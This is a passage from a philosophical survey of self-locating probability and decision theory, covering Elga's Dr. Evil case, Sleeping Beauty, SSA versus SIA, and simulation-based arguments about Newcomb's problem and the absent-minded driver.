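Builes's main positive argument for indifference is that it keeps Dr. Evil and Dup from disagreeing. Suppose Dr. Evil thinks he is probably the original. Dup has the same evidence and reasons in the same way, so he thinks he is probably the original too. The two men then disagree about which of them faces torture, although neither has evidence that the other lacks. If both are indifferent, each giving equal probability to being the original and being the duplicate, they agree.

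Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, replies that the disagreement would show that someone is irrational only if one credence were uniquely rational, and she argues that none is. When people wonder what time they woke up, a biological process has determined the answer, and their credences should reflect how that process works. No process assigns a person to Dr. Evil's body or to Dup's. Once the facts about both men are known, there is no further physical fact for a credence to reflect.

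Adlam argues that in practice these credences only express how much someone cares about each duplicate. She adapts an example in which five copies of a person wake with very different body masses, not knowing which copy they are. Someone who cares equally about all five will bet as if she were equally likely to be any of them, while someone who thinks heavier copies matter more will bet as if she were probably one of the heavy ones. On this view neither is irrational, so Dr. Evil may surrender or refuse depending on how much he cares about Dup's suffering and the original's plans.

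This would explain why Indifference has been so hard to prove, but it changes the question. Elga's Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates. He wants to know whether he himself is about to suffer. Adlam answers that the two men will reason identically, so neither can find a strategy that favours himself over the other. That is true, but Dr. Evil can still wonder what will happen to him even if he can't favour himself.

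### Two kinds of scepticism

Elga uses his Indifference principle to separate two kinds of sceptical hypothesis. An ordinary one, such as that nothing exists except a single deluded brain in a vat, conflicts with most of what you believe about the world, so you can reasonably give it very little credence even if you can't rule it out. A self-locating one conflicts only with your belief about where you are. The philosopher Hartry Field used to tell a story about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats when he notices that the program supplying their experiences is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man is confident that many of those brains are in states just like his own, then under Indifference he isn't entitled to the usual bias against scepticism and should be confident that he is one of them.

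Elga admits some discomfort with where this leads. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in the same state as his, each facing torture if it *did* surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil could then make millions. The fate of the Earth would depend on who had made more brains.

Cosmology raises a similar worry, because some theories predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, last a moment and have random experiences. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens if good science supports a theory on which most minds with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Under a strong form of indifference, you must either reject the theory or believe that you are massively hallucinating. The paper therefore explores a bias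 against believing that you are one of the deceived. If the bias makes any deceived position ten times less probable than an undeceived one, Dr. Evil's credence in being Dup falls from 1/2 to 1/11, or about 9 percent. With the payoffs in the table, he should then refuse, but by a narrow margin.

But Dup may not be deceived once he has read the message and taken it seriously, and Dogramaci and colleagues warn that obvious definitions of deception give wrong results. If deception means having experiences that don't match reality, someone who knowingly shines a red light on a white wall might have to conclude that the wall is red. The bias can also distort beliefs about chance. One version, with the same factor of ten, can require a person to be about 65 percent confident that a fair coin will land heads, just because heads would lead to the birth of a deceived person. Another version avoids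 this, but it requires people to treat their own existence as evidence about how many other people exist and how many of them are deceived.

Two of the four, Dogramaci and Schoenfield, had earlier argued against indifference more directly. Their *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* (2024) argues that even evidence of countless Boltzmann duplicates does not confirm that you are one. In the 2026 draft, they accept their critics' view that these arguments gave no reason to reject indifference beyond the sceptical consequences everyone already expected.

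### Does the argument need computationalism?

Dr. Evil's predicament doesn't depend on the mind being a computation. Dup is a flesh-and-blood copy, and Elga needs only that being Dup feels just like being Dr. Evil. Dogramaci and colleagues state the usual assumption behind this, that neural duplicates have the same experiences and evidence. Searle could agree, since a duplicate brain would have all the causal powers of the original. So someone who thinks no program could have a mind has as much reason as anyone to take the Force's threat seriously.

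Computationalism matters if the Force has only simulated Dr. Evil on a computer. If he is certain that no simulation is conscious, he knows that he isn't Dup, and he can refuse to surrender. If he is certain that this one is conscious, Elga's Indifference principle again gives him a credence of one half that he is Dup. If he is unsure, he has to divide his credence between a world with one mind like his and a world with two. The principle applies only in the second world, where he is equally likely to be either mind. It doesn't settle how confident he should be that there are two.

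## How should you reason when the number of copies is itself unknown?

If Dr. Evil is unsure whether the Force's simulation of him has a mind, he could keep whatever confidence he already had that it does. Or he could treat his own existence as evidence that it does, reasoning that a world with two minds like his gives him two ways to exist. Philosophers have mostly debated this choice through a puzzle that doesn't involve computers.

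### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes an experiment in which researchers put a subject, usually called Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

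Halfers answer 1/2, a position David Lewis defended in 2001. They argue that Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew that she would wake at least once. She therefore learns nothing new by waking, and her credence should stay at 1/2.

Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga also gives an argument that doesn't rely on repetition. Beauty is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday.

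1. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day. So the two tails situations are equally probable.
2. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, since they wake her on Monday either way. If she learned that it was Monday, she would be predicting a fair toss still to come, and should give heads 1/2. So the two Monday situations are equally probable.

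All three are then equally probable, and heads has a probability of 1/3.

Halfers have to reject the second step. A halfer assigns probability 1/2 to heads-Monday and 1/4 to each tails situation, so on learning that it is Monday she should raise her probability for heads to 2/3. Lewis accepted this, but it is hard to believe that anyone should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads.

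Thirders also face an awkward result, because Beauty knows on Sunday that she will lower her credence in heads on Monday, although she will learn nothing unexpected about the world. Elga attributes the change to the date becoming relevant to how the coin landed. When Beauty wakes, she thinks it may be Tuesday, and if it is, the coin must have landed tails.

A variant by the philosopher Cian Dorr makes the change less mysterious. The researchers now wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, a bell rings after an hour. When she wakes, she could be in any of four equally probable situations. If the hour passes without a bell, she can rule out Tuesday with heads, which leaves heads with a probability of 1/3. The original puzzle differs only in that she is never woken on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*,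 doubts that this difference could matter, and halfers need to explain why it does.

The puzzle also works with copies. Suppose the coin toss determines whether a computer runs a program once or twice, with the same memories and surroundings each time, and that each run has a mind. No amnesia drug is needed, because the second run starts without any memory of the first. Elga's argument still applies, since his Indifference principle treats two people and two times alike. The halfer's argument looks weaker, because an instance that remembers hearing the plan can be sure that *some* instance was going to exist, but it isn't obvious that it can be sure that *it* was. A halfer can still ask what it would mean for this instance not to exist while another exactly like it did.

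### Two rules for counting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two assumptions that turn these intuitions into general rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a set of observers called your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers.

To compare Carlsmith's versions, let pr(w) be the probability of each possible world w on ordinary evidence, before you consider which observer you are. Let n(w) be the number of observers in w whose evidence is exactly like yours, and r(w) the number in your reference class. The sums run over all worlds v that you consider possible.

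SSA: P(w) = pr(w) × [n(w) / r(w)] ÷ Σ pr(v) × [n(v) / r(v)]

SIA: P(w) = pr(w) × n(w) ÷ Σ pr(v) × n(v)

SSA therefore favours worlds in which observers like you are a large *share* of the class, and SIA favours worlds with a large *number* of them. If only runs of the program belong to the reference class, SSA leads to halfing and SIA to thirding:

| | Weight of heads (one run) | Weight of tails (two runs) | Probability of heads |
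|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 × 1/1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 2/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SIA | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/3 |

Dr. Evil's probability of being the simulation depends on c, the probability he initially gives to the claim that the simulation has a mind like his. It is c/2 under SSA, with a reference class of minds like his, and c/(1 + c) under SIA. With the payoffs used earlier, he should surrender if his probability of being the simulation is above 10 percent. This requires c to be above 20 percent under SSA, but only above about 11 percent under SIA. If c is 15 percent, he should refuse under SSA and surrender under SIA.

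### Who belongs in the reference class?

If a halfer counts only observers with exactly the same evidence, n and r are always equal, and SSA ignores evidence that matters. Suppose a computer runs ten instances however a fair coin lands. If it lands heads, one instance sees a red screen and nine see blue. If it lands tails, all ten see red. An instance that sees red should think tails much more likely. SIA and an SSA that counts all ten instances both give heads a probability of 1/11, but SSA with the narrowest class leaves it at 1/2.

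So SSA needs a wider reference class, and nobody has a principled way to say how wide. In Carlsmith's example, heads creates one human and nine chimpanzees, while tails creates ten humans. Under SSA, someone who wakes up human should give heads a probability of 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to the class and 1/2 if they don't. SIA gives 1/11 either way.

The same trouble arises with simulations. A simulation you can't distinguish from yourself must be in your reference class, because you might be that simulation. But suppose a coin toss leaves one biological person alone if it lands heads and adds nine simulated people if it lands tails. Each simulated person sees a label reading "simulation", and the biological person sees none. If the labelled people count, the biological person should give heads a probability of 10/11, because only one person in ten is unlabelled after tails. If they don't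 count, the probability is 1/2, as it is under SIA. Computationalism doesn't settle whether they count. It implies that the labelled people have minds, but the class is supposed to contain everyone the person "could have been", and it is unclear what that means for someone who knows they are not simulated.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing prior probabilities, about which reasonable people also differ. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world, while a choice of reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts. Even "observer" may have no clear boundary, according to the website Reducing Suffering, which gives an arrow pointing at itself as an uncertain case.

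SSA's answer of 1/2 depends on a narrow reference class. Neal shows that if Beauty's class also includes everyone else's wakings, SSA puts her credence in heads close to 1/3. With a thousand other wakings, she has one of 1,001 after heads and two of 1,002 after tails, so her share of the class is nearly twice as large after tails.

### Neal's rule without a class

Neal rejects both assumptions in favour of what he calls full non-indexical conditioning. Under this method, you use Bayes' theorem to update on the fact that someone with exactly your memories and other knowledge exists, leaving out the self-locating fact that this someone is you. The method doesn't require a reference class.

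For Beauty this usually gives thirding. No two wakings are exactly alike. On one day a fly on the wall crawls up, on the other it crawls down, and her pulse differs slightly. Let ε be the chance that any one waking includes exactly the experiences she is having now. After heads, the chance that such a waking occurs is ε. After tails there are two opportunities, so if they are independent the chance is 2ε − ε². The probability of heads is therefore

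ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1 / (3 − ε)

which is almost exactly 1/3 when ε is tiny.

The rule stops working when exact duplicates are likely. In a large enough universe, someone has your exact memories whichever theory is true, so their existence can't help you choose between theories. You couldn't even trust an instrument reading, since somebody would remember that reading whether or not it was correct. Neal calculates that the universe would have to be enormous for this to happen. If each of a brain's 100 billion neurons stored a single bit, the number of possible sets of memories would have about 30 billion digits, while the observable universe has room for perhaps 10⁴² observers in its whole history. He proposes ignoring, for now, universes large enough to make duplicates likely. Reducing Suffering calls this unconvincing, partly because Neal's own rule favours large universes, in which someone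 like you is more likely to exist.

Running copies of a program on one computer causes the same failure. If both runs receive identical inputs, ε is in effect 1 and the second run gives your experiences no extra chance to occur, so the rule gives 1/2 instead of 1/3. Carlsmith points out that the rule also gives the wrong answer in cases like the red and blue screens, if the runs are otherwise identical. Someone with a red screen and your memories exists either way, so the rule leaves heads at 1/2. Neal thinks it may be impossible in principle for Beauty to have identical experiences on both days, but a program on a digital computer can easily have them in both runs. His rule is therefore least dependable for the copies to which computationalism most clearly applies (whether identical runs make two minds is a separate dispute).

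### Companions who share your evidence

Neal tests these rules without relying on his own. He starts from the idea that you should agree with a companion who has all your information and reasons well. He gives Beauty a companion, the Prince, whom the researchers wake on both days however the coin lands, erasing his memory in between as they do hers. When the Prince wakes and finds Beauty awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because she is certain to be awake with him if the coin landed tails but has only an even chance of being awake if it landed heads. Beauty knows everything he knows and can follow his reasoning, so Neal sees no grounds for her to answer 1/2. He thinks her answer also shouldn't change if the Prince is behind a curtain or isn't there at all. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) also uses a Prince to argue for 1/3.

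A halfer can reply that Beauty and the Prince have different evidence, since he might have found her asleep but she could never have found herself asleep. Neal's Sailor's Child problem makes this reply hard to maintain. A sailor visits one woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child and haven't seen the guidebook either. Your mother had an even chance of having you after heads and was certain to have you after tails, so she should give heads 1/3. It would be strange for you to disagree with her because you could never have observed that you weren't born.

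SSA can pass the test if companions share a reference class. If Beauty and the Prince both count all their wakings together, they both get 2/5. But this number changes whenever another companion joins them, and it is neither 1/2 nor 1/3, the two answers people usually defend.

### What each rule costs

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well. The universe contains a trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion trillion on the second. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, since the second theory is already a trillion times more probable. Even if the experiment then favours the smaller universe by a thousand to one, she still considers the larger one a billion times more probable.

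SIA can make Dr. Evil just as presumptuous about the mind. Suppose the Force has run a million simulations of him, and he begins only 15 percent confident that such simulations have minds like his. Under SIA, the fact that he exists should raise his confidence above 99.999 percent, which would nearly settle a central dispute in philosophy.

Neal defends part of the philosopher's reasoning with another imagined companion. On a theory that the astrophysicist Leonid Marochnik published in 1983, Earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy, so there may be ten to a hundred times fewer of them than if they formed everywhere. Under SIA, people who don't know where the Sun lies should count their existence against the theory. Neal imagines that intelligent beings live inside every star. Those in the Sun would be surprised to find an inhabited planet orbiting it if such planets were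 rare, so they would count our existence against the theory by the same factor, without assuming SIA. But Neal has no similar argument for SIA when the theories differ in the *size* of the universe. In that case, he thinks we have too little basis for prior probabilities to draw any clear conclusion.

Carlsmith defends SIA mainly by comparison. He admits that the philosopher's confidence is a very bad result, but thirders already accept the reasoning behind it. If two wakings count twice as much as one, it is hard to see why a trillion shouldn't count a trillion times as much. He also says nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who gave SSA a 10 percent chance might still give the smaller universe a probability of about 10 percent once the experiment favoured it.

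SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans or 200 trillion, and ordinary evidence gives early extinction a probability of 10 percent. If the reference class is all humans, people born as early as us make up a thousand times larger share of the class in the shorter history, so the probability of early extinction rises to 99 percent. This reasoning is called the Doomsday Argument. SIA cancels the increase because both histories contain the same number of people with our evidence. Bostrom has considered leaving brain emulations out of the reference class, which could block the argument if most of the 200 trillion would be emulations. Carlsmith objects that this chooses the class to fit the desired answer.

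He thinks SSA does even worse when the extra people don't exist yet. Suppose you are the only person alive, and a boulder is rolling towards a puppy you can't reach. You have a button that would create a trillion people who could easily tell they weren't you, and you resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. If those people would belong to your reference class, SSA implies that you should expect the boulder to swerve, because otherwise you would be an absurdly unusual member of that class.

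In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) tries to avoid the problems with both standard answers. His Beauty assigns heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes and still does after learning that it is Monday, because the news changes her reference class. Carlsmith objects that this news should make her less confident in tails, since it rules out only a tails situation. He also argues that if people may narrow their reference class to those who share their latest evidence, they will again ignore the evidence of the red screen.

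Carlsmith concedes that SIA has a problem he can't solve. SIA seems to make you certain that the universe contains infinitely many people in your situation, and then gives no way to compare infinite worlds, since they all have infinite weight. SSA also has problems with infinite worlds, and *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) suggests that philosophers still disagree about Beauty partly because every known approach leads to some paradox. These problems are a reason to distrust all of these rules in cosmology, but a weaker reason to give up thirding when a coin decides between one copy and two, because the arguments from the bell and the sailor's child involve no large numbers.

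Even with finite numbers, SIA can lead you to predict that you will soon believe something that is probably false. In another version of the boulder story, you set up a machine that will make a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if the boulder swerves, and then enter such a room yourself. Beforehand, under SIA, you should expect the boulder to roll straight. Once inside, you should be confident that it swerved, since nearly everyone who could be having your experience exists only if it did. You could leave yourself a note saying that the puppy is almost certainly dead. But if the boulder swerves, a trillion copies will remember the same note and be misled by it. Carlsmith concludes that whether to write it depends on how much you care about the copies being right.

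## Does the chance of being the simulation give a causal decision theorist reason to take one box?

The causal case for two-boxing assumes that the player can't affect what is in the opaque box. A player who might be the simulation can't rely on that, because the simulation's choice determines what the predictor puts there.

In Lewis's version of CDT, the player now has four hypotheses to consider instead of two. Assume for the moment that the player wants the original to end up with as much money as possible, whichever of the two they are. The original then receives:

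| | Player is the original, box full | Player is the original, box empty | Player is the simulation, original will take one box | Player is the simulation, original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in the first two columns, and one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 in the last two. If p is the player's probability of being the simulation, the expected advantage of one-boxing is

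p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,001,000 − $1,000

At p = 1/2 this comes to $499,500, the figure Cooper and colleagues give. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, assigns each of the four columns a probability of one quarter, which makes one-boxing worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750. The difference is again $499,500, and it would be the same however the player divided the probability within each pair of columns.

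The advantage of one-boxing disappears only when p falls to 1/1001, or about 0.1 percent, so the argument can apply even to people who doubt computationalism. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the predictor has created a second mind like theirs should assign a probability of about 0.5 percent to being that mind under SSA (counting only minds like theirs), or about 1 percent under SIA, and either is high enough to favor one-boxing.

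The threshold is so low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the clear one. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Bentham's Bulldog, uses a version with $1,000 in the clear box and possibly $2,000 in the opaque one, which raises the threshold to one third. A player who was certain that there is a second mind should still take one box, with an expected advantage of $500. A player who was only 50 percent confident would have no reason to prefer one box, because their probability of being the simulation would be at most one third.

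### Many simulations, or many players

A probability of one half assumes one simulation and one real player. Suppose instead that the predictor runs nine simulations of the player, picks one at random and predicts whatever that one chose. Under Elga's Indifference principle, the player should be 90 percent confident of being a simulation. This higher probability doesn't strengthen the case for one-boxing, because each simulation has only a one in nine chance of determining the prediction. The expected gain from one-boxing is 9/10 × 1/9 × $1,000,000, or $100,000, and the expected cost is 1/10 × $1,000, or $100. The gain is a thousand times the cost, as it was with one simulation.

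Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor that runs some number of simulations can also be modelled as running one more and ignoring it, which changes the player's probability of being a simulation but not which ways of choosing CDT can endorse.

The way the predictor combines the results does matter. Suppose it runs three simulations and follows the majority. A player who is sure that all the other instances will take one box knows that their own choice can't change the prediction. Taking both boxes then costs them nothing if they are a simulation and gains them $1,000 if they are the original, so CDT favours it. But if all the instances reason like this, the predictor will leave the box empty.

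Randomising can help. If each instance independently takes both boxes about one time in 6,000, a split vote is just likely enough that CDT favours neither choice, so the player can keep to the policy. This is also the best policy to choose in advance, although it beats always taking one box by only about eight cents. But runs of one deterministic program can't vary independently, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their version of CDT doesn't work well for agents who can't randomise.

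One simulation can also serve for many players. Suppose 100 exact duplicates each face their own pair of boxes, and the predictor fills all 100 opaque boxes or none of them according to what a single simulation chooses. Each player's probability of being the simulation is now only 1/101. But if they are the simulation, taking one box adds $100,000,000 to what the real players receive. If all of them want the group to have as much money as possible, the expected advantage of one-boxing is

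1/101 × $100,000,000 − 100/101 × $1,000 ≈ $989,109

With M real players, the advantage of taking one box is $999,000 × M/(M + 1). It grows with the number of players, even though a player's chance of being the simulation falls. With a million players, that chance is far below 1/1001, but the 1/1001 threshold was for a choice that fills one box, and the simulation's choice now fills a million.

This depends on the players sharing their aims. Suppose there are M real players, each of whom wants money only for themselves, and the simulation cares about the winnings of just one of them. The advantage of one-boxing is then ($1,000,000 − M × $1,000)/(M + 1). This is about $8,900 with 100 players and zero with 1,000. With more than 1,000 players, CDT favours taking both boxes.

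Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) gives a general reason why the numbers balance when aims are shared. Updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that looked best in advance. Taylor considers problems in which only the final outcome matters and an agent may face the same choice several times without remembering the earlier occasions. She proves that in such problems CDT can endorse any policy that is optimal in advance, provided the agent uses SIA to judge where they might be. Newcomb's problem is covered if the predictor's simulation counts as one of the occasions.

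When the predictor follows the majority of three simulations, CDT can endorse a worse policy as well as the best one. It can endorse always taking both boxes, because no single instance could fill the box by choosing differently. So CDT doesn't by itself lead everyone to the best policy.

### Why would the simulation care?

All these sums count money that the original receives. The simulation receives none of it, and the predictor may switch the simulation off as soon as it has chosen. Dr. Evil had a selfish reason to surrender, because he might have been Dup and the threat was to Dup. A selfish player who might be the simulation has no similar reason to take one box.

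Neal offers two reasons why the simulation might still prefer one box. One is that the player may have planned all along to give the money to a worthy charity. This reason works well because such a player wants the charity to have the money whether they are the original or the simulation.

Neal also suggests that the simulation may have sympathy for the original. Let s be the value to the simulation of each dollar the original receives, as a fraction of its value to the original. If the player is equally likely to be either, the advantage of one-boxing is s × $500,000 − $500, which is positive whenever s is above 1/1000. Most people would probably care at least that much about someone with their own memories and the same family to support.

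*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* is less confident about this assumption and concedes that the argument may fail there. It adds that anyone designing an agent would want a simulation of that agent to care about the real one. That may be so, but a designer's preferences don't tell us what a selfish person wants.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that decision theory generally assumes self-interest, and that a self-interested simulation would care about itself and not about "the version in the real world". If so, s is zero, and two-boxing is better unless the player is certain of being the simulation. The claim about decision theory is too broad, since CDT can be applied to any aims, including charitable ones. But Newcomb's problem is usually about someone who wants the money for themselves, and the objection works for a completely selfish player.

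The argument does assume a particular kind of selfishness. A player called Ann might want Ann to be rich, or she might want "me" to be rich. These desires amount to the same thing until someone copies her. After that, a simulation with the first desire still wants the original to have the money, while a simulation with the second wants it for itself. A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *Where do selfish values come from?* compares the way people refer to themselves to a file offset, a number that records where some data begins in a computer's storage. The same number on another computer leads to different data.

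The same discussion contains an argument that the second kind of selfishness is unstable. Suppose you are about to be copied, and one of the two resulting people will choose between one unit of pleasure for themselves and two units for the other. If you expect to be either person with equal probability, you should hope that the chooser chooses the two units for the other, because your expected pleasure is then one unit instead of half a unit. But a chooser as selfish as you are will take the one unit, so you would want to become less selfish before the copying.

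The player in Newcomb's problem has a similar reason to change. If they learn that the predictor will scan their brain tonight, they should hope the simulation will care about the original. A simulation that wants money only for itself will probably take both boxes, and the original will then miss out on the million, so people with this preference tend to end up with less money.

But this is a reason to change one's aims before the scan. A selfish player who is already looking at the boxes can agree that changing would have been better, and still say that taking both boxes is the best way to get what they now want. A critic who calls this irrational has to hold that people should act on the aims they would have chosen in advance. It is hard to see why that principle should apply to aims but not to choices. If it applies to choices too, it supports one-boxing directly, because one-boxing is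 the best policy to choose in advance, whether or not the player might be a simulation. The reply from instability may be correct, but it relies on a kind of reasoning that the simulation argument was supposed to let causal decision theorists avoid.

*Where do selfish values come from?* doesn't resolve this either. It considers whether people should freeze their selfish values, go back to the values they had before they became selfish, or keep values they know are unstable. It concludes that selfishness may raise as many philosophical problems as altruism.

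### Is this still causal decision theory?

Some commenters on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* think that a theory is no longer CDT if it lets a choice affect an earlier prediction. Those who replied point out that nothing here affects the past. The simulated player chooses, the predictor bases its prediction on that choice, and then the original, who is a different person, makes a separate decision. Cooper and colleagues write that the agent can influence either its physical choice or the prediction, but never both.

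Unusually, the player doesn't know which decision they are making. One reply compares this with knowing from family lore that you are descended from someone famous, but not whether you are their grandchild or great-grandchild. Nobody thinks CDT stops working for people who are unsure of such things. This seems right, because the player still uses Lewis's formula and only their beliefs about what their choice might cause have changed.

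These beliefs also weaken one of Nozick's arguments for two-boxing. He imagined a friend who can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend saw, they would want the player to take both, so Nozick argued that the player should do what they know the friend would advise. Neal answers that if the player is the simulation, the friend may not really be there. If the friend is there and understands the situation, Neal thinks they would advise taking one box. That is plausible if the predictor may have simulated the friend too, because the friend would then be as unsure as the player. A friend who knew they were real would know that the player beside them was also real, and should still recommend both boxes. But the player can't just follow that advice, because it is good only for the original and the player may be the simulation.

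Whether any of this vindicates CDT depends partly on how we define Newcomb's problem. In Nozick's version, the player knows that the predictor has already acted. A simulation that believed this would be wrong, so anyone who knew it would know that they were the original, and CDT would still favour two boxes. The simulation argument therefore doesn't show that CDT favours one-boxing in Nozick's problem. But it may show that a player facing a predictor that runs accurate simulations can't know that they are in Nozick's problem.

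Neal thinks this is a fault in the problem, because we have to accept a fantastic assumption, that somebody can predict difficult choices almost perfectly, and then reason as if everything else were normal. He makes the same complaint about Searle's Chinese room. To run the program in their head, a person would have to be about a billion times faster than any real person, so we shouldn't trust our intuitions about what else might be going on in that person's head.

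A causal decision theorist can accept all this and recommend one box against a predictor that runs simulations. But CDT can recommend opposite choices against two predictors with identical records if one simulates the players and the other reads their genes, whereas under EDT it doesn't matter how an accurate predictor works. Causal decision theorists will think CDT is right to distinguish them, since only the simulating predictor gives the player any chance of affecting the prediction. One-boxers who were persuaded by how much richer one-boxers become will see the same winnings in both cases, and may regard CDT's agreement with them in the simulation case as a coincidence.

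## Can the same reasoning handle every kind of predictor?

The simulation argument is simplest when the predictor always predicts what a simulation of the player chose. Many predictors would be less reliable. Suppose one is right only 75 percent of the time, whether the player takes one box or both. Cooper and colleagues model such a predictor as tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor is equally likely to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the player and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. One-boxers then find the box full three times in four, and two-boxers one time in four.

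Suppose the opaque box contains $2,500 when full, and the clear box contains the usual $1,000. Judged in advance, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625, so one-boxing is the advance-optimal policy.

A player who is already looking at the boxes is in nearly the same position as Sleeping Beauty, with one instance after heads and two after tails. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4. We again assume that the player wants the original to have the money, so one-boxing gains $2,500 if the player is the simulation and loses $1,000 if the player is the original.

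| | Probability of being the simulation | Expected gain from one-boxing | Expected loss from one-boxing | CDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | $833 | $667 | One box |
| Halfing | 1/4 | $625 | $750 | Two boxes |

With the traditional $1 million in the opaque box, CDT recommends one-boxing under either rule. The rules lead to different choices only when the full box holds between $2,000 and $3,000. One-boxing is the best policy to choose in advance whenever the full box holds more than $2,000, the same threshold at which a thirder switches to one-boxing.

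Halfing also has the odd consequence that CDT can recommend different choices against two equally accurate predictors. Suppose a second predictor simulates every player but reverses the result a quarter of the time. It is also right 75 percent of the time, so every way of choosing earns the same on average as before. But there are always two instances, so halfers and thirders agree that the probability of being the simulation is 1/2. If the simulation takes one box rather than two, the chance of a full box rises from 1/4 to 3/4. One-boxing therefore has an expected gain of 1/2 × 1/2 × $2,500, or $625, and an expected loss of $500. A halfer who follows CDT should take one box against this predictor and two against the other, while a thirder should take one box against both.

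### The absent-minded driver

Thirding matches the advance-optimal policy for a general reason, which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) found while studying a puzzle about forgetting. Their paper, *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second exit leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

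Even without a predictor, the driver in this story may face the same decision twice without knowing whether it is the first or second time, just as a player may not know whether they are the simulation or the original.

If he can't randomise, he should plan to continue, because a plan to exit would always take him off the highway too early. But if he makes that plan and then reaches an exit, he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting now seems to be worth 2, while the plan is worth only 1. He knew at the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed, yet he now wants to abandon the plan. He may then reason that he would have left at an earlier exit for the same reason, so this must be the first exit and he should continue after all.

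Randomising gives him a better plan. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the plan's advance value is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He should therefore exit with probability 1/3.

Does he still want to follow this plan when he reaches an exit? Following it, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three. A thirder goes by the expected number of visits to each place, so the probability of being at the first exit is 1 / (1 + 2/3), or 3/5. Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4, or 8/5. If he continues now and follows the plan at any later exit, he can expect

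3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two choices are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in departing from it. To check this under CDT, you suppose that the agent follows the policy in all other choices and ask whether a different choice would do better just this once.

The same plan is not ratifiable for a halfer, who assigns a probability to each whole trip and then divides it equally between the exits reached on that trip. On one trip in three, he reaches only the first exit, so the probability of being at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would want to continue every time.

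Piccione and Rubinstein also show how a halfer can lose money. Suppose that at every waking, someone in Beauty's position can accept a bet that pays $1.10 if she wakes only once and costs $1 if she wakes twice. A halfer who cares only about expected winnings accepts every time. Half the time she wins $1.10, but the other half she pays $1 twice. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) argues that Beauty shouldn't maximise the expected value of her bets. But Abramowitz finds that even with a betting strategy designed to do well in the long run, a halfer can still be led to accept sets of bets that guarantee a loss, while a thirder can't. These results count against combining halfing with CDT more than against halfing itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) describe two natural combinations, CDT with thirding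 and EDT with a form of halfing.

### What does the driver control?

The defence of the driver's plan assumes that his choice at this exit is a single event. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that he could instead suppose that whatever exit probability he adopts now, he will adopt again if he reaches another exit. If he reasons this way and holds the probability that he is at the first exit fixed at 3/5, he will want to exit with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an advance value of about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

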